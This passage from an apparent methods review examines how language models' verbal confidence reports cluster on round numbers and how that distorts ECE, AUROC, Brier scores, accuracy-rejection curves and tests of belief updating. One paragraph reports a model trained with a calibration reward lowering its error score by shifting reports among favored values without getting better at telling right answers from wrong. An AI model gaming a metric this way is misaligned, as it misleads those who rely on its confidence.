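where H is the share of right answers with high confidence, F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.09.

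The comparison of scales included a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. The average efficiency was 0.70 on a scale of 0–5, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. All seven models had higher efficiency on 0–20 than on 0–100, with gains from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B, while the accuracy of their answers hardly changed. The gain stayed the same for the two models tested at higher temperatures and for GPT-5.2 under two other wordings of the prompt.

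A 0–20 scale has 21 levels, five percentage points apart, which are the same levels that a model rounding to fives already has on a 0–100 scale. Finer steps therefore can't explain the gain, and the models would have to use those levels more informatively.

### How a heap can cross the cut

The cutoffs are 0.9 and 0.95, the same values where the reports cluster. The table shows which numbers count as high confidence on each scale.

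| Scale | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

On the 0–100 scale, both Llama 4 models report 90 most often, which falls just short of the lower cut for a high value. GPT-5.2 most often reports 95, which passes the lower cut but falls just short of the higher one. On the two shortest scales, only the maximum counts as high at either cut. A small change in the number a model reports most often can therefore move a third or half of its reports across a cut.

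Suppose a model sorts its answers into "sure", "fairly sure" and "unsure". Of its right answers, 70% are sure, 20% fairly sure and 10% unsure. Of its wrong answers, 40% are sure, 20% fairly sure and 40% unsure. On a 0–100 scale, it rates the three groups 95, 90 and 80, so only the sure answers are above the 0.9 cutoff, and meta-d′ is 0.78. On a 0–20 scale, it rates them 20, 19 and 16, so the fairly sure answers are also above the cutoff, and meta-d′ rises to 1.03. This 32% increase comes entirely from the cutoff, because the model sorts its answers the same way both times and its AUROC is 0.68 on both scales. The improvements in meta-d′ that Dai and Wang report are smaller, ranging from 2% to 10%.

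In signal detection theory, every cut of the confidence scale gives the same meta-d′ if confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. There is little reason to trust that assumption when the reports sit mostly on three values.

The denominator, d′, is also a problem. It normally comes from the answers to a two-way choice, not from confidence. Dai and Wang calculate it from the confidence reports again, with a different cut, so the ratio partly compares one cut with another. Their averages suggest that the scale affects d′. Dividing meta-d′ by the ratio gives Llama 4 Maverick a d′ of about 1.94 on 0–20 and 2.01 on 0–100, although it answered equally well on both. Some of its gain in efficiency on 0–20 may come from the smaller denominator.

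A better test would compare the AUROC on each scale for the same questions and report the uncertainty in the difference. The AUROC uses the order of all the reports and needs no cutoff, but Dai and Wang give it only for the standard scale. Another test would use half the questions to find how often answers given each number are correct, replace the number with that frequency, and calculate the Brier score on the other half. The score would then not depend on whether a model expresses the same judgment as 18, 19 or 95, so any remaining advantage for the 0–20 scale would be real.

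Jhang's experiment suggests that unusual scales can make answers less accurate, though it didn't test 0–20. In the preregistered experiment, four models solved problems whose correct probability follows from Bayes' rule, answering on 0–100, 0–13 or 0–15. The shorter scales raised the average error by 6.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Part of that increase may come from the awkward conversion, since 70% is harder to turn into thirteenths than into twentieths. When the problems stated their information as percentages, the shorter scales also cut the share of answers that repeated a number from the problem, from 31% to under 2%.

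Models can also give the top score to most questions when the scale is very short. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 300 puzzles that didn't include enough information to solve them. In a typical puzzle, a pencil is in one of two boxes and the question is whether it is in the blue one. On a confidence scale from 1 to 5, the model wrote 5 for 80% of the puzzles, but when it answered in ordinary words, it expressed certainty in only 14%.

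They then strengthened 20 features inside the model that drive expressions of uncertainty. This changed 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences to uncertain ones, but lowered only 1 of 241 wrongly certain numbers below 5. The average score, weighted by token probabilities, fell slightly, but the model had put so much probability on "5" (95% on average) that the written number rarely changed.

### Where the round numbers come from

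Dai and Wang attribute heaping to training text, in which some numbers are much more common than others. As evidence, they examined the token probabilities of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B at the point where each writes its confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five received 92.4% of the probability on the top tokens in Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen. On the 0–20 scale, these shares fell to 67.3% and 69.8%. Across conditions, they correlated with the share of multiples of five in the written reports at 0.93 and 0.91.

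The software chooses each written number using the model's token probabilities, so a close correlation between those probabilities and the written numbers is nearly guaranteed. The correlation would be just as close if the model favored round numbers because people preferred tidy answers during later training, or because it can judge its own accuracy only roughly. The token probabilities show that round numbers dominate before sampling, which rules out sampling as the source, but they do not show how the model came to favor those numbers.

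The paper also doesn't explain how the Qwen figure was calculated. Qwen models write numbers digit by digit, so a first token of "9" could begin "93" as well as "95". Calculating how much probability falls on multiples of five therefore requires combining the probabilities of both digits.

Dai and Wang attribute the lower shares on the 0–20 scale to a shortage of familiar round numbers, but multiples of five are slightly more common there, making up 24% of the available values, compared with 21% on 0–100. A simpler explanation is that a model that would write 95 on the 0–100 scale writes 19 on the 0–20 scale, which would mean it rounds percentages regardless of the numerals that express them. On the 3–38 scale, most reports were multiples of five, even though 95% of the way up is about 36. This suggests a preference for certain numerals, and models may have both habits.

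Xiong and colleagues suggested that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. This claim is narrower than saying that models favor common numbers, because a number such as "100%" also appears in text about cotton or orange juice. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found signs of this imitation in how a model responded to phrases. GPT-3 answered 47% of trivia questions correctly when the prompt introduced the answer with a hedge such as "I think it's", and 40% when the prompt used an expression of certainty. In a popular training dataset, hedges were associated with answers on question-and-answer websites and expressions of certainty with questions, so the model may have been following that pattern. Because this finding concerns phrases, it doesn't settle why models prefer particular numbers.

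How often numbers appear in general text also doesn't explain why the models differ. Gemini gives 100 most often, GPT-5.2 gives 95 and the Llama 4 models give 90, although all of them were presumably trained on much of the same web text. Even the two Qwen3 models differ in the number they give most often. Later training could plausibly explain these differences, but nobody has isolated its effect here.

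In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) examined training data more directly, using models whose training text is public. For each answer, they retrieved ten training documents resembling the question and answer, and ten resembling the request for confidence and the number given. They then estimated which documents had more influence on the stated confidence by checking whether training on a document would move the model's parameters in a similar direction to training on that confidence statement.

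In OLMo2-13B, the documents about the question won 0.78 of these comparisons for every one they lost to the generic confidence documents. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, they won 1.42 for every loss. So the 13B model's confidence seems to come more from general talk about confidence than from the subject at hand, while the reverse seems true of the 7B model. The method is indirect, since nobody retrained the models without the documents, and it does not address round numbers in particular.

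Researchers could test more directly whether imitation is the cause by training copies of one model on texts that are identical except for the numbers in their statements of confidence, with 87 common in one set and 93 in the other. If each copy's answers clustered at the number common in its texts, imitation would be the cause. Comparing a model's answers before and after its later training would show when the preference for certain numbers appears.

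### From numbers to words and back

Models also used few distinct values in a different kind of experiment. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models a probability from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate call, they asked the same model what number the phrase stood for. A model might turn 72 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, an error of three points. Each model returned between 8 and 23 distinct numbers over 150 such round trips.

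Some error is unavoidable with so few numbers. If a model uses k evenly spaced values, each one covers an interval 100/k wide, and a random starting number is on average a quarter of that width from the nearest value. The smallest possible average error is therefore 25/k. Any error above that comes from badly spaced values or from inconsistency between the two directions.

| Model | Distinct numbers returned | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
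|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, so Mistral-7B did worse than a model that ignored the question.

These results are weaker evidence of heaping than the confidence reports. The experiment started from only 26 different numbers, so even a perfect model would have returned only 26 of the 101 possible values. Converting numbers to words and back also loses detail, because English has few common phrases that distinguish neighboring probabilities such as 72% and 75%. The experiment does show that a model that uses more numbers does not necessarily preserve more information. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different values and gpt-oss-20b returned 23, but GPT-5.4 came closer to the starting number on average.

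## Eight confidence values on a sentiment test: how repeated values distort evaluation scores

When a model states the same confidence for many answers, evaluation scores can depend heavily on how researchers handle the repeated values. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-32B on 872 movie-review sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment test. The model labeled each sentence as positive or negative and gave its confidence in the label from 0 to 100. It used only eight confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its reports were exactly 95.

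The model used at most 12 confidence values on each of three larger tests, which involved grading sentiment on a five-point scale, sorting questions by topic and judging how well products matched a search. A shorter scale didn't help, as the model used seven values and mostly wrote 8 or 9 when asked for confidence from 0 to 9 on SST-2. When it could reason before answering, the five most common values still made up 89% of its reports, down from 92%, averaged over the four tests.

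### The accuracy-rejection curve

A company that sorts reviews automatically might accept the model's confident labels and send the rest to a person. The accuracy-rejection curve shows how much more accurate the accepted labels would be. To draw the curve, a researcher first records the accuracy with every answer accepted. She then rejects all answers at the lowest confidence value, records the accuracy of the rest, and repeats this with the next value up. Each round adds a point, with the share of rejected answers on the horizontal axis and the accuracy of the remaining answers on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, so a larger area is better.

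With eight values, there are few points. On SST-2, one cutoff rejects 23.6% of the answers and leaves an accuracy of 97.9%. The next cutoff rejects 39.7% and leaves 98.7%. A company that needs 98% has to reject 39.7%, because there is no cutoff in between. (Merdjanovska and colleagues designed their digit-weighted average to fill such gaps.)

The gap consists of about 140 sentences with the same stated confidence. The two accuracies imply that the model labeled about 133 of them correctly, so the company would send those 133 to a person along with the seven mistakes it wants to catch.

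### Straight lines between a few points

Many researchers join the points with straight lines before they measure the area. Merdjanovska and colleagues found this in the public code of several earlier studies. The popular software library scikit-learn has a general function that joins points this way but none specifically for this curve. On SST-2, the straight line passes through 98% accuracy at a rejection rate of about 25.6%, although no confidence cutoff produces that result. A stepwise curve instead stays at the last accuracy the model reached until the next real cutoff.

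The choice changed the ranking of five ways to measure Qwen3-32B's confidence. The figures are averages over the four tests.

| Method | Area with straight lines | Area with steps | Change in rank | Share of answers at the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling: how many of four replies agree | 0.808 | 0.683 | 1st to 5th | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 2nd to 4th | 92% |
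| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 3rd to 2nd | 93% |
| Average stated confidence over four replies | 0.741 | 0.734 | 4th to 1st | 45% |
| Token-level probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 5th to 3rd | 0% |

Consistency sampling fell from first place to last. It did the same among the four methods that the researchers could test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where its score dropped from 0.814 to 0.703. The score for token-level probabilities stayed the same because those values hardly ever repeat.

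A made-up case with similar totals suggests where the inflation comes from. Suppose all four replies agree on 80% of the questions, and 69% of those answers are right, compared with 49% of the rest. Overall accuracy is then 65%. Rejecting the answers without full agreement raises accuracy to 69%, and no higher cutoff is possible because the remaining answers are all tied. By convention, the curve still ends at 100% accuracy, when every question has gone to a person. If a straight line joins 69% to 100%, the area under the curve includes accuracies the method can't reach. The area is 0.81 with straight lines and 0.68 with steps, close to the reported fall from 0.808 to 0.683.

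One objection to steps is that the company could reject some of the tied answers at random. On SST-2, this would reach 98% accuracy on average at a rejection rate of about 26%, so a straight line between two real cutoffs is a reasonable estimate. But random rejection among the most confident answers doesn't change their accuracy on average, so it can't justify the final line up to 100%. In the made-up case, random rejection gives an area of 0.69, much closer to the stepwise figure.

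*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) offers a cleaner rule. It plots the wrong answers that the user accepts as a share of all questions, averaged over every possible order of the tied answers. A user who accepts nothing accepts no wrong answers, so the curve starts at zero without a special convention. A straight line across each group of ties then gives exactly the average result of choosing among them at random. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that the usual formula for the area under a closely related curve assumes there are no ties, so ties need some rule of this kind.

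Drawing straight lines between points on a curve can also reverse a comparison outside text classification. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026) examined models that look for unusual events in images and video. It used the precision-recall curve, which relates the share of alarms that are correct to the share of events the model catches. With straight lines, one set of scores had an area of 74.1% under the curve and another had 70.6%. With a stepwise sum, the first set's area was only 50.7%, below the second set's 70.3%.

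### What a calibration error of zero can hide

ECE, by contrast, can miss differences in accuracy among answers with the same stated confidence. Suppose a model marks 100 answers as 95% certain, but has a 100% chance of being right on 50 of them and a 90% chance on the other 50. On average, 50 + 45 = 95 answers are right, so its calibration error is zero. But a user who could tell the two groups apart would need to check only the second group to find all the mistakes, five on average.

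Researchers call the error caused by such hidden differences "grouping loss". *Beyond calibration* (2022) found that it can remain large in image and language models after their confidence has been well calibrated. For the image model ConvNeXt, grouping loss was larger than calibration loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also found grouping loss in language models, where groups of answers differed in accuracy despite having similar confidence.

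The Brier score can reveal what ECE misses. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, sort the answers into groups with the same stated probability. Let w be a group's share of all answers, r its stated probability and a its accuracy, and let A be the accuracy over all answers. Then

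calibration error = Σ w(r − a)²

resolution = Σ w(a − A)²

uncertainty = A(1 − A)

The sums run over the groups. This calibration error uses the squared gaps, whereas ECE uses their absolute size. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and higher resolution improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

In the example, the uncertainty is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If the model writes 95% every time, all its answers fall into one group, so the resolution is zero and the Brier score is 0.0475. If it writes 100% for the easy questions and 90% for the hard ones, each group's accuracy is five percentage points from the average. The resolution is then 0.05² = 0.0025, and the Brier score falls to 0.045. The calibration error is zero in both cases.

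Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied this split to small Qwen2.5 models on trivia and math questions. The models stated their confidence by choosing from five phrases, which the researchers converted into probabilities and compared with agreement among ten replies. The researchers also tested a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states. All three measures were available for 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

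| Measure | ECE with ten bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten replies | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. Its values stayed near the overall accuracy, so they were about right on average but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among replies had twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, which more than made up for the worse calibration in the Brier score.

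ECE can rank a more useful forecast below a less useful one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance has an ECE of zero. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her ECE is about 0.01, because one in five of her favorites wins instead of one in ten. Yet her Brier score is 0.0085, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.0099.

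Training can exploit this weakness too. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, training with a reward for calibration lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model shifted its reported confidence among a few favored values without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. From an easier to a harder set of math problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

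### Favored numbers at the edges of bins

ECE also depends on how researchers divide the confidence scale into bins, and round numbers often fall exactly on the bin edges. Suppose a model says 90% for 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 95% for another 50, of which 44 are right. It is underconfident by six points in the first group and overconfident by seven in the second.

If a single bin runs from 90% to 100%, the average confidence is 92.5%, the accuracy is 92%, and the ECE is 0.005, because the errors at the two confidence values nearly cancel. With bins five points wide, the two values fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.065. Even with bins ten points wide, the ECE rises from 0.005 to 0.065, a factor of 13, if the software counts 90% in the bin below.

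Dai and Wang compared two ways of forming ten bins on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Equal-width bins each cover ten points of the scale, while equal-mass bins each contain about a tenth of the answers. Each model's answers and confidence reports were the same under both methods. GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-mass bins, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.115 and 0.078. On the 0–20 scale, the differences between the methods shrank to 0.006 and 0.007.

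Using 20 equal-width bins instead of 10 also raised GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.102 (24%) and Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.145 (26%). However, the paper's text describes GPT-5.2's increase as about 13%, and the paper elsewhere lists the model's ECE for the same test and scale as 0.07. These numbers, like the paper's accuracy figures, may be unreliable, but the problem with bins follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on them.

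Equal-mass bins don't solve the problem of repeated values. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 40.8% of its MMLU answers, so at least three of the ten bins would contain only 95s. The software has to split these identical reports across several bins, and nothing in the reports determines which answer goes in which bin.

### Alternatives to bins

The simplest alternative is to group answers by the exact number the model wrote. Heaping makes this practical, since a model that uses eight values needs only eight groups. This method has no bin edges. Opposite errors at different values also can't cancel, so the ECE is at least as high as with any set of bins that keeps identical reports together.

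Rare confidence values can show large gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. If a model gives 90% confidence for ten answers, and each really has a 90% chance of being right, their accuracy will differ from 90% by seven percentage points on average. With 500 answers, the average gap is about one point. Researchers should therefore report how many answers received each value and treat the gap at a rare value as uncertain.

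Smoothed calibration error replaces bins with a weighted average over neighboring confidence values. The data determine the neighborhood's width, so the researcher doesn't choose a number of bins. According to *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), it measures calibration more precisely than ECE but has the same major drawbacks. It would still be zero in the example where every answer is marked 95%, because smoothing can't separate identical reports.

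The Brier score needs neither bins nor smoothing. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

However, Brier scores are hard to compare across different sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues consider a test in which half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers her score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1. They recommend reporting the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together.

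Each of these scores also needs a confidence interval. A common method, the bootstrap, draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the main analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, the best and worst of the three confidence measures differed in ECE by 0.007, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. Because this interval includes zero, ECE couldn't be used to rank the measures, although their resolution differed widely on the questions they shared.

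### What ties do to AUROC

Repeated values also make AUROC depend heavily on the half credit it gives for ties. Suppose a model gets 80 answers right and 20 wrong. It states 95% confidence for 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and 80% for the rest. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 600 of them and lower confidence in 200, and the remaining 800 are ties. With half credit for the ties, the AUROC is (600 + 400)/1,600, or 0.625.

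The result would be 0.375 if every tie counted as a loss and 0.875 if every tie counted as a win. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) describes these as the pessimistic and optimistic ways to resolve ties. Half credit equals the average result of ordering tied items randomly, and is equivalent to drawing a straight line across the tied section of the curve. Straight lines are therefore correct for AUROC, although they inflate the area under an accuracy-rejection curve. Some software instead processes tied items one at a time. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* found this in the evaluation for a set of crime videos, where it imposes an order on frames with equal scores.

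The wide range between 0.375 and 0.875 also makes a low AUROC hard to interpret. The model may have no information that separates the tied answers, or it may have rounded that information away. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) sorted the continuous scores of competing methods into five categories before calculating AUROC. This makes the comparison fairer by putting coarse and fine methods on a similar scale, but it discards any extra information in the finer scores.

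In extreme cases, the score depends on very few answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of their confidence reports were 95 or higher. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and Cacioli attributes this modest success to the few reports below 95.

Cacioli recommends checking confidence data before calculating a score. The data fail if they contain fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the reports lie on the same side of 50%. The first condition is a sensible warning, but the second is too strict for an accurate model. Qwen3-32B would fail it on SST-2, where its lowest reported confidence was 60%, even though rejecting its less confident answers raised accuracy.

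### Why good scores don't show good updating

Researchers can calculate any of these scores before and after a model sees evidence, but a model can score well both times without the scores showing how its individual beliefs changed. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 claims, and 180 are true. After it reads evidence about every claim, its confidence rises to 92% for 100 claims, of which 92 are true, and falls to 88% for the other 100, of which 88 are true. The model rounds both values to 90%.

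Its ECE is zero before and after the evidence, its Brier score stays at 0.09, and its AUROC stays at 0.5. All 200 beliefs moved in a useful direction, but a model that ignored the evidence would get the same scores.

If resolution or AUROC rises after the model sees the evidence, its new reports separate true claims from false ones better than its old reports did. We can also use the Brier score to check the size of the updates. When beliefs are calibrated and follow Bayes' rule, the score falls on average by the mean squared size of the updates. In the example, unrounded updates of two percentage points would lower it by 0.02², or 0.0004. If the mean squared change in the stated probabilities is much larger than the fall in the score, the model is overreacting or its reports are noisy. But a model that never changes its stated probabilities also passes this check, because both quantities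 are zero.

Tests that compare two related confidence reports come closer to measuring an update, but they can be easy to pass when the reports are near the top of the scale. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked a Qwen reasoning model questions that take two steps to answer. They then asked only for the second step and supplied the correct answer to the first. Confidence should not be lower on this easier task, because anyone who can answer the whole question can also answer its second step.

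The model's stated confidence broke this rule on 4.9% of the questions. When Matta and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among 16 replies, the figure was 31.0%. Some of those violations may be due to chance, because two sets of 16 replies can differ even if the model's confidence is the same. But the low figure for stated confidence is weak evidence of consistency, because nearly all the stated values were at the extremes of the scale, and a model that reports near-certainty both times will almost never break the rule.

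## One sentence of evidence: how often the stated probability does not move

Jhang tested updating more directly, by giving models a single new sentence that should raise or lower the probability of a claim. The stated probabilities mostly moved in the right direction, but in two small models, 16% to 29% of the sentences did not change the stated probability at all. The models may still have updated in some of these cases.

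### Separate calls for each claim

The sentences come from a dataset that Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*. They started with captions of photographs and with claims that the captions leave open. Crowd workers then wrote sentences that would make each claim more or less likely. Here is one item:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Scene | Two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills. |
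| Claim | The men are farmers. |
| Strengthening sentence | The dog is a sheep dog. |
| Weakening sentence | The men are studying a tour map. |

Jhang drew 240 items from different photographs, each with one sentence that strengthens the claim and one that weakens it. To get the prior, one call asked the model to read the scene and judge by common sense how likely the claim was. To get the two posteriors, two more calls each added one of the sentences after the words "Here is something else you learned". Because the calls were separate, the results may not carry over to a conversation in which a model revises its own earlier answer.

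Jhang asked for either a single probability, with decimals allowed, or a weighted average of five estimates, with each weight reflecting how likely that estimate seemed. In one item, about an older woman at a computer, the weakening sentence placed her at a counter in an Apple store. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave estimates of 15, 20, 12, 25 and 8%, with weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, for an average of 16.95%.

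The main experiment tested 13 models in 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way. Qwen3-8B ran both on a local computer and through an online service, and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The local Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, answered all 240 items, and the other configurations answered 120. Five configurations, including gpt-6.1-sol, ran inside command-line tools whose built-in instructions Jhang could not control, so their results reflect both the model and the tool.

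### Average movement hides the unchanged answers

Jhang's main measure is the average movement in the right direction. For one item, it is

movement = ½[(S − prior) + (prior − W)] = (S − W)/2

where S is the stated probability after the strengthening sentence and W the one after the weakening sentence. If a model says 60% at first, 80% after the strengthening sentence and 30% after the weakening one, the movement is 25 points.

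With a single estimate, the average ranged from 16.1 points for Xing4.0-29B to 28.9 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The lower limits, adjusted for multiple tests, were above 12 points in all 15 configurations, so these models clearly used the evidence.

But the prior cancels out of the formula. If the model's first answer in the example had been 80%, the strengthening sentence would have left it unchanged, and the movement would still be 25 points. A model can therefore have a large average movement and still leave many answers unchanged. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort moved further on average than Claude Sonnet 5.5, by 26.6 points against 22.0, yet its answer stayed the same almost twice as often.

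Jhang also presented each sentence as hearsay by starting it with "Someone said that". This reduced the average movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. One would expect weaker evidence to move the probability less, but the dataset has no benchmark for how much a rumor should count.

### Where the unchanged answers went

The table uses published rates for seven configurations to show how often the stated probability moved the right way, moved the wrong way or stayed the same. It gives each share with one estimate and then with five, pooling strengthening and weakening sentences. The last column counts an unchanged probability as half right, as AUROC does with a tie.

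| Model | Unchanged | Right direction | Wrong direction | Right, with unchanged as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.2% → 0.8% | 54.6% → 58.6% | 16.3% → 40.5% | 69.2% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 19.6% → 5.2% | 65.8% → 65.8% | 14.6% → 29.0% | 75.6% → 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 13.3% → 2.1% | 80.4% → 84.6% | 6.3% → 13.3% | 87.1% → 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 10.4% → 0% | 84.6% → 88.8% | 5.0% → 11.3% | 89.8% → 88.8% |
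| gpt-oss-120b | 9.2% → 0.4% | 74.6% → 78.3% | 16.3% → 21.3% | 79.2% → 78.5% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 8.3% → 3.3% | 82.5% → 87.1% | 9.2% → 9.6% | 86.7% → 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.5% → 0.8% | 84.6% → 87.5% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 88.3% → 87.9% |

Unchanged answers nearly vanished when five estimates were averaged, but this alone is weak evidence of hidden updating. An average such as 16.95% rarely repeats, so even a model that ignored the evidence would almost never give the same number twice. Answers that had been unchanged would instead move at random, half of them in the right direction, and the last column would stay about the same. It should rise only if the five estimates contain information that the single number left out.

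It rose only for gpt-6.1-sol, from 86.7% to 88.8%. Of the 240 sentences this model was given, 12 fewer left its number unchanged, 11 more moved it the right way and one more moved it the wrong way. This fits hidden updating, but the gain in the last column is only five sentences, so it could be due to chance.

Qwen3-8B read 480 sentences. With five estimates, 69 fewer sentences left its stated probability unchanged, but movements in the right direction stayed at 316 while movements in the wrong direction rose from 70 to 139. Choosing a direction at random for 69 sentences would have added about 35 right movements, so the new format did worse than breaking ties at random. OLMo-2-7B was similar, with about six additional wrong movements for each additional right one.

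The other four configurations fall in between, with 37% to 44% of the net change in the right direction. Their scores in the last column fell by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points, so their totals look much like the result of random tie-breaking with slightly more noise.

### Why the totals can't settle the question

These totals don't show which sentences changed groups, so quite different changes could produce the same totals. For gpt-6.1-sol, perhaps 12 sentences that had left its number unchanged began to move it, six the right way and six the wrong way, while five that had moved it the wrong way began to move it the right way. That would also add 11 right movements and one wrong one. In this case, the unchanged answers would have hidden no useful information, and the improvement would have come from sentences that had already moved the number. Averaging five estimates could have that effect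 by reducing random error.

Qwen3-8B's totals are equally consistent with a great deal of hidden updating. They would match the published ones exactly if, of the 69 sentences that began to move its number, 55 moved it the right way and 14 the wrong way, while another 55 switched from right to wrong. In that case, rounding would have hidden many correct updates, and the five-estimate format would have revealed them while making an equal number of other correct updates wrong.

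Other researchers could decide this by following each sentence through both formats, because Jhang has released the individual answers. If 12 sentences that had left gpt-6.1-sol's number unchanged split 11 to 1 in favor of the right direction, chance alone would produce a split that favorable about three times in 1,000.

Such a count would still need repeated calls to allow for noise. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether models' probability judgments fit together, handles a similar problem by asking the same question in three wordings. Inconsistency that scatters around zero is noise from the wording, while inconsistency that stays away from zero under every wording means the judgments conflict. Averaging over three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance, which the study also subtracts. To apply this design to updating, one would ask for each prior and posterior several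 times and check whether the finer number keeps moving in the same direction.

### Ceilings and sentences with no clear bearing

Some stated probabilities do not change because they are already at or near an end of the scale. Jhang counted answers of 5% or less and 95% or more, giving the prior half the weight and each posterior a quarter. With a single estimate, these made up 29.6% of the total for the local Qwen3-8B, 42.0% for OLMo-2-7B and 25.2% for gpt-6.1-sol.

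A ceiling blocks strengthening sentences and leaves weakening ones free to act, so it should make the two kinds differ.

| Model | Strengthening sentences with no change | Weakening sentences with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 22.9% | 16.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 9% | 8% |

The gap in Qwen3-8B suggests that a ceiling explains some of its unchanged answers. It can't explain why one weakening sentence in six also had no effect. For OLMo-2-7B there is no gap at all, though a similar number of priors stuck near zero could have evened out the two rates. (In the four other configurations in the earlier table, the rates lay between 6.7% and 15.0%.)

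The five-estimate format reduces rounding, but it also cut the share of extreme answers to 4.3%, 4.9% and 14.4% in the same three models. A prior of 100% cannot rise, but if it becomes an average of 93%, a strengthening sentence can raise it, and that movement in the right direction has little to do with rounding to fives. Repeating the comparison only for items with priors between, say, 20% and 80% would separate the two causes.

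A sentence may also have no real bearing on the claim, and then the probability should stay the same. Rudinger and colleagues had three other workers rate each sentence on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". The table shows their ratings of the sentences about photographs.

| Writer's intention | Raters agreed with it | Raters judged the opposite | Neutral | No agreement |
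|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen | 89.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| Weaken | 77.2% | 8.9% | 1.0% | 12.9% |

Raters judged few sentences neutral but disagreed about many more. Together, the neutral and disputed sentences made up 7.4% of strengtheners and 13.9% of weakeners, or roughly 11% overall. In the five configurations with the fewest unchanged answers, the stated probability stayed the same at a similar rate, 7.5% to 13.3% of the time. Those unchanged answers may have come mainly on sentences that people would also have found unclear, although nobody has checked whether these are the same sentences.

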